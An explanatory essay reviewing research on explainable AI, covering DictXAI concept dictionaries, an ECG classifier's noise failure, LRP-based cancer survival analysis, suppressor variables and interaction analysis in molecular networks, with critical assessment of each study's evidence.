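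Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, published in October, found a way to change the terms of the explanation without changing the model. Montavon is the last author and one of three corresponding authors. Their method, DictXAI, uses a dictionary of patterns that people can inspect, such as pen strokes or heartbeat shapes. It has three steps:

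1. **Describe the input with a few patterns.** The method looks for weights $\alpha_j$ on the patterns $\mathbf{d}_j$ that come close to reproducing the input x while keeping most of the weights at zero:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

2. **Add back whatever is missing.** The patterns never reproduce the input perfectly, so the method treats the remainder as one extra pattern. The model therefore receives exactly the original input and makes the same prediction.
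3. **Share out the prediction among the patterns.** With LRP, each pattern takes a share of every input feature's relevance, in proportion to how much of that feature it supplied.

Suppose a signal has two readings, 4 and 2, with relevances of 8 and 4. Pattern A supplies 3 of the first reading, and pattern B supplies the remaining 1 and all of the second reading. A then gets three-quarters of the 8, which is 6. B gets the other 2 plus the 4 from the second reading, which is also 6. The total is still 12, but it is now divided between named patterns. A leftover pattern has no name, so the explanation is useful only if that pattern gets little of the relevance.

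Schnake and colleagues say that DictXAI is faithful because its scores add up to the prediction and don't jump when the input changes slightly. Neither property shows that the scores are right, since very different LRP rules can all produce scores that add up to the prediction. They also argue that pixel-flipping can't fairly compare methods that explain in different units, so they tested whether the explanations were useful for particular tasks instead.

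#### Removing a watermark from digits

The first task used handwritten digits. The researchers added a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every 6 in the training data, so that a network could recognise a 6 by its watermark. They then used each explanation method to find the elements that carried the watermark, removed those elements from the images and trained on the cleaned images. In the final test, the watermark appeared on digits of every class.

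With DictXAI, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy from training on clean images for the stripe, within 0.2 points for the signature, and equal to it for the dotted line. DictXAI did best after removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, whereas LRP required removing 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels. Four other methods did no better than the original network on the stripe and the dotted line.

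The researchers chose which patterns to remove using an oracle mask, a map of exactly where the watermark was, rather than having a person look at the explanations. The experiment therefore shows that DictXAI can separate a watermark from a digit, but it doesn't test whether a person would recognise the watermark among hundreds of patterns. The researchers also report each method's accuracy at the best amount of removal, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

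It is also unclear how they retrained the networks. The main text describes training a new network from scratch, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the original ones for ten more rounds. This matters because they argue that cleaning the data protects any model later trained on it, and training from scratch would be much better evidence for that.

#### Predicting a failure on heart signals

The second task used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each heartbeat contains a sharp spike called the QRS complex, which appears as the signal spreads through the main pumping chambers. An unusually wide spike can indicate heart disease. The researchers trained a network on ten-second recordings to tell narrow spikes (85 milliseconds or less) from wide ones (105 or more), leaving out those in between, which probably made the task easier. The network was right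 on 95% of the test recordings.

Ordinary LRP heatmaps correctly put the relevance on the spikes, but they don't show how the network judged the spikes' width. For DictXAI, the researchers built a dictionary of 300,000 wave shapes with known widths and described each recording with at most 150 of them. The explanations suggested that the network mainly looked for wide spikes and answered "narrow" when it didn't find any.

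This led to the prediction that noise hiding the spikes would push the network towards "narrow". The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the recordings, and moderate amounts had that effect. In a clinic, a noisy recording from a patient with a dangerously wide spike might therefore come back as normal, without any warning.

This is better evidence than the digit experiment because the researchers learned something new from the explanation about how the model would behave, and then checked it. It isn't conclusive, because with only two classes a guess about the direction had a fair chance of being right, and the effect reversed under extreme noise. No cardiologists took part in the test. They might need help with the patterns, because the dictionary gives a wave's width at half its height, while doctors measure a spike from start to finish. A 100-millisecond spike therefore corresponds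 to a pattern only about 50 milliseconds wide.

### Hidden layers and "human-AI alignment"

DictXAI is similar to the sparse autoencoders used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe a network's internal features and computations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe the activity in a hidden layer with a few features from a large dictionary. Schnake and colleagues note that DictXAI's first step would be conceptually equivalent to a sparse autoencoder if an encoder calculated the weights. The main difference is that DictXAI applies its dictionary to the input, while most work with sparse autoencoders applies it to a hidden layer.

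They give several reasons for staying with the input. A single hidden neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and hidden layers in different networks are hard to compare. A sparse autoencoder adds another trained model, which may itself be opaque or fail on unfamiliar data. An input pattern such as "a wave 50 milliseconds wide" means the same thing for every network.

One argument for sparse autoencoders is that they aim to separate the mixed neurons into features with one meaning each. They can also look for concepts that no fixed set of input patterns captures, such as "horse". A horse can appear in any pose, size or colour, so a sum of pen strokes or waves describes it poorly. If a network has such a concept, it is in the hidden layers. DictXAI can't yet handle raw text or images of varying size, and its dictionaries may become impractically large for complex inputs, whereas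 researchers already use sparse autoencoders on language models.

DictXAI suits the functional understanding that Montavon chose in 2017, and it works well for signals that experts already describe in terms of shapes. But researchers who want to know how a network represents something internally have to look inside it. Both approaches need controls, because both can make a random network look interpretable. Méloux and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders and found seemingly interpretable features in random networks. DictXAI would also describe a random network in named patterns, because the names come from its dictionary.

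Schnake and colleagues write that DictXAI fosters "human-AI alignment", by which they mean expressing a model's decisions in concepts that human experts use, such as the width of a heartbeat. In AI safety, alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. An explanation could be perfectly aligned in Schnake and colleagues' sense and still show that the model is doing something harmful.

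The 2021 review discusses safety mainly for systems whose mistakes could be fatal, such as those used in medical diagnosis. It suggests that a truly safe model may also need formal verification, a mathematical proof of how the system will behave. Its warnings about deception, like those in Montavon's talk on trust, concern people who manipulate explanations. None of the papers discussed here considers a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals, so they give no basis for attributing a view on that to Montavon.

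## Cancer patients and molecules: learning about the world from a model

Montavon set out the scientific use of explanations in a lecture called *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI*. The poster for the *AI for Systems Medicine* lecture series at the Max Delbrück Center (MDC), a biomedical research institute in Berlin, dates the lecture to 10 December 2025. In the abstract, Montavon argues that XAI can do more than verify models. Combined with a powerful model, he writes, it can "filter out weak correlates in the data" and find the combinations of variables that best predict an outcome, which a basic correlational analysis can't do.

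Suppose researchers have records of smoking, yellow fingers and lung cancer. Smoking and yellow fingers both correlate with cancer. A model trained on both variables with enough data can learn that yellow fingers add almost nothing to a prediction based on how much someone smokes, and a faithful explanation would then give them almost no relevance. But if nobody had recorded smoking, yellow fingers would be the best clue available, and the model would use them.

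### From data to a hypothesis

Getting from a data set to a claim about the world takes four steps, and any of them can fail:

1. Researchers collect data. The data have to include the variables that matter, and cases like the ones the researchers want to learn about.
2. They train a model to predict the outcome. It has to predict well on new cases, using relationships that also hold outside this data set.
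3. They explain the predictions. The explanation has to be faithful to the model.
4. They turn the explanation into a hypothesis. A high relevance score only means that the model used a variable. The researchers still have to show that the variable is associated with the outcome and, if they hope to change the outcome, that it is a cause.

Montavon is optimistic about the second step. In slides with the same title from October 2025, Montavon concludes that researchers can avoid many misleading correlations by using a lot of data, powerful models and some extra techniques, and that recent networks focus more on causal features, "making observational studies increasingly attractive". The evidence is a comparison of the horse classifier with its successor, which looked at the horse instead of the copyright tag, and a similar comparison of image models from 2012 and 2014 on cats.

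This is weak evidence for a claim about medicine. Nobody knows in advance which of a patient's blood values are causes, whereas anyone can see which part of a photograph is the cat. Even the network that ignored the copyright tag used strips of padding to recognise aeroplanes.

### Predicting survival for 15,726 patients

The main medical example in the slides is a study that Montavon co-wrote, *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025). It used the records of 15,726 patients across 38 types of solid tumour. All had started systemic treatment (drugs that act throughout the body) at University Hospital Essen between 2007 and 2022. The researchers described each patient by 350 markers, including blood tests, earlier diagnoses, tumour mutations, and the amounts of muscle and fat visible in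 CT scans.

They trained one network to predict survival and another to predict the time until the next treatment. Each small network has a single hidden layer and gives every patient a risk score. To test the scores, they compared pairs of patients and measured the fraction in which the one with the higher score died first. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The survival network reached 0.762 on patients outside its training data. In a comparison averaged over cancer types, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the standard staging system and 0.69 for a simple statistical model with ten markers.

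LRP then divided each patient's risk score among that patient's markers, giving positive shares to those that raised the predicted risk. Hospital records have many gaps, so the researchers entered each incomplete marker as two numbers, x and 1 − x, or as two zeros when the value was missing. A missing test therefore gets no relevance, while a measured value of zero can still receive some.

The same measured value can contribute differently to the predicted risk in different patients. C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, usually raised the predicted risk. In one patient with high CRP, LRP did not show it raising the risk, possibly because that patient also had many platelets and little urea in the blood. Across all patients, high CRP raised the predicted risk most when platelet counts were low.

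#### What was new?

Most of the prominent findings confirmed what doctors already knew. Keyl and colleagues ranked the markers by the average absolute size of each marker's share over all patients. CRP came first, followed by the thyroid hormone fT3, a standard rating of how well patients cope with daily life, whether the cancer had spread, and the enzyme LDH. Earlier studies had linked all of these to survival. LDH mattered most in melanoma and testicular cancer, as expected.

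The study also produced several kinds of new claim:

- fT3 may matter more for prognosis than doctors currently recognise.
- Some markers mattered in unexpected places. For example, the liver enzyme AST was very important in cancer of the urethra, and muscle volume was most important in vulvar, uterine and testicular cancers.
- Of 8,294 pairs of markers, 1,373 interacted, which means that one marker's contribution depended on the other's value. The researchers say that nobody had described the exact interaction between CRP and platelets before.

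To check their results, the researchers applied the same approach to 3,288 US patients with advanced lung cancer, using 18 variables. For the markers in both data sets, the effects matched closely, with a correlation of 0.9. This is good evidence that the main patterns are not specific to one hospital in Essen.

The new claims got much less testing. The US data contain no urethral or testicular cancers, and the comparison between cancer types included groups with as few as 20 measured patients. For interactions, the correlation between the two data sets was 0.59 (p = 0.021), which implies that the researchers could compare only about 15 pairs. BIFOLD lists a follow-up preprint from July 2026. Judging by its title, the new model learns from patients' whole treatment histories instead of only their data at the start of treatment, and the work covers more than one healthcare system.

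Some of the results show why an association may not be causal. Gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, lowered the predicted risk. Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may write down such a minor complaint when a patient has no acute, life-threatening condition. If so, the association is real and LRP correctly identified it, but gastritis itself doesn't help patients live longer. The same caution applies to drugs, because doctors choose which patients get them.

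### A variable that only removes noise

Stefan Haufe, of the Technische Universität Berlin and Charité, has a more basic objection. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that LRP and many other methods give importance to variables that have no association with the outcome. These variables, called suppressor variables, help a model by cancelling out noise in another variable.

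Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. One sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = \text{signal}$$

Suppose the signal and the noise are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. The second sensor is useless on its own, since guessing the signal from it would be right half the time. The first sensor alone allows 75% accuracy, because a reading of 0 could mean either signal. A model that subtracts one from the other is always right. The basic LRP rule explains its predictions like this:

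| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

In the two middle rows, the noise sensor gets all the relevance. The average absolute relevance over the four rows, calculated as in the cancer study's ranking, is 1 for each sensor. A researcher who read this as a list of discoveries would conclude that both sensors were equally informative about the signal.

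LRP's explanation of the model is correct. In the second row, replacing x₂ with 0 changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so the model does depend on x₂. Wilming and colleagues calculated that pixel-flipping also gives importance to a suppressor, so faithfulness tests wouldn't expose the problem either. But if the noise changed, both sensors would change together and the prediction would stay the same.

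More data and a better model don't solve this, because the best possible model uses the suppressor. In Wilming and colleagues' more general version, the noise in the two sensors has strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise is twice as strong in the first sensor, the ratio is −1.8, so the sensor with no information about the signal gets almost twice the weight of the informative one.

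Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model would compare a patient's reading with what is normal for their age. An explanation of the model would then assign relevance to age, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

#### How much does the objection rule out?

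Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to mark a variable as important only if it is associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for all the main uses of explanations, including checking models.

This seems too strict for checking models. An engineer would want to know that the model depends on the noise sensor, because its predictions will go wrong if that sensor breaks. The objection still matters here because people can misread a correct explanation. A doctor might reject a sound model for using age, or an auditor might see relevance on gender and assume discrimination when the model was only using gender to correct another measurement.

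The objection is much stronger when researchers use a model to learn about the world, because they want to know about the disease and the relevance score describes the model. In his abstract, Montavon leaves room for suppressors by promising the most predictive *combinations* of variables, and x₁ and x₂ together are such a combination. The problem arises when researchers turn the combination into a ranking of single variables, as in the cancer study.

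Haufe had proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern approach. It measures each variable's covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is the signal, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This removes the suppressor x₂, which only helps the model. However, the pattern approach would include yellow fingers again, because they vary with the predicted cancer risk even if the model ignores them. LRP removes variables the model doesn't need, so a researcher could learn something from using both methods.

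A comparison by Keyl and colleagues serves a similar purpose. They fitted a separate survival model to each marker and compared its effect with the one LRP had found. A pure suppressor would have no effect on its own, so the two results would differ. Across all markers in the Essen data, the correlation was 0.85, which suggests that most were not mainly suppressors, though some may have been. It also means that a much simpler analysis would have given a similar answer for many markers. LRP's distinctive contribution is the interactions and the explanations for individual patients, which are harder to check this way.

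The researchers also hid a random half of the inputs at each training step, to encourage the network to learn from each marker separately. This should weaken suppression, because the second sensor is often hidden, but it doesn't remove it. If a linear model is trained this way on the sensor example to minimise squared error, x₂ still gets half the weight of x₁, instead of the same weight. Keyl and colleagues describe their markers as reasonably independent, but the markers include height, weight and body mass index, which is calculated from the other two.

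### Checking explanations against known physics

Chemistry allows a check that the cancer study lacks, because physicists already know a lot about how atoms affect one another. In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2024), Esders, Schnake and colleagues, including Montavon, studied two networks, SchNet and PaiNN, that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Chemists use such networks to simulate how molecules move because exact quantum calculations are very slow.

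The networks pass information from atom to atom. A version of LRP gives a score to each route the information takes, and the researchers used these scores to work out how strongly each pair of atoms interacted according to the network. They then compared the results with four principles that nobody had built into the networks:

- The strength of an interaction should depend on the types of atom and on the property being predicted. The networks had learned this.
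- Some properties, such as total energy, are roughly the sum of contributions from different parts of the molecule. Others depend on the molecule as a whole, so predicting them should involve atoms that are further apart. The networks had learned this too.
- Two pairs of atoms at the same distance should interact differently if their neighbours differ, and they did.
- At long range, interactions should weaken with distance according to a power law. For example, one common type of force falls off with the seventh power, so doubling the distance makes it 128 times weaker. The networks violated this principle.

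The violation could have been a fault in the explanation rather than the networks, so Esders and colleagues also looked at the simulations, which don't depend on LRP. Networks that departed too far from the principles produced unstable simulations, even when they predicted energies and forces very accurately. This makes it more likely that the explanations reflected something real about the networks.

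But the study tested the networks against known physics, so it is closer to a check on the networks than to a discovery. It supports using the method on molecules where the answer is unknown. It provides little evidence about whether the method works on blood tests, where the variables, the networks and the possible confusions are different.

In biology, the nearest equivalent is a database of earlier findings. Montavon's slides describe a study that used LRP to find interactions between proteins in cancer patients. The Reactome database already contained 56 of the 100 strongest interactions, out of 10,731, compared with 42 for an established method called GENIE3. This is a fair sign that the LRP approach finds real interactions more often than GENIE3 does. The other 44 interactions could be discoveries, but the database can't show which of them are real.

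Keyl and colleagues accept that their approach won't replace randomised trials, and suggest using it to find hypotheses for trials to test. The hormone fT3 would be an obvious candidate. High levels were associated with a better prognosis, but severe illness can itself lower them. To find out whether fT3 affects survival, doctors would have to raise it in a randomly chosen group of patients and see whether they lived longer than the rest.
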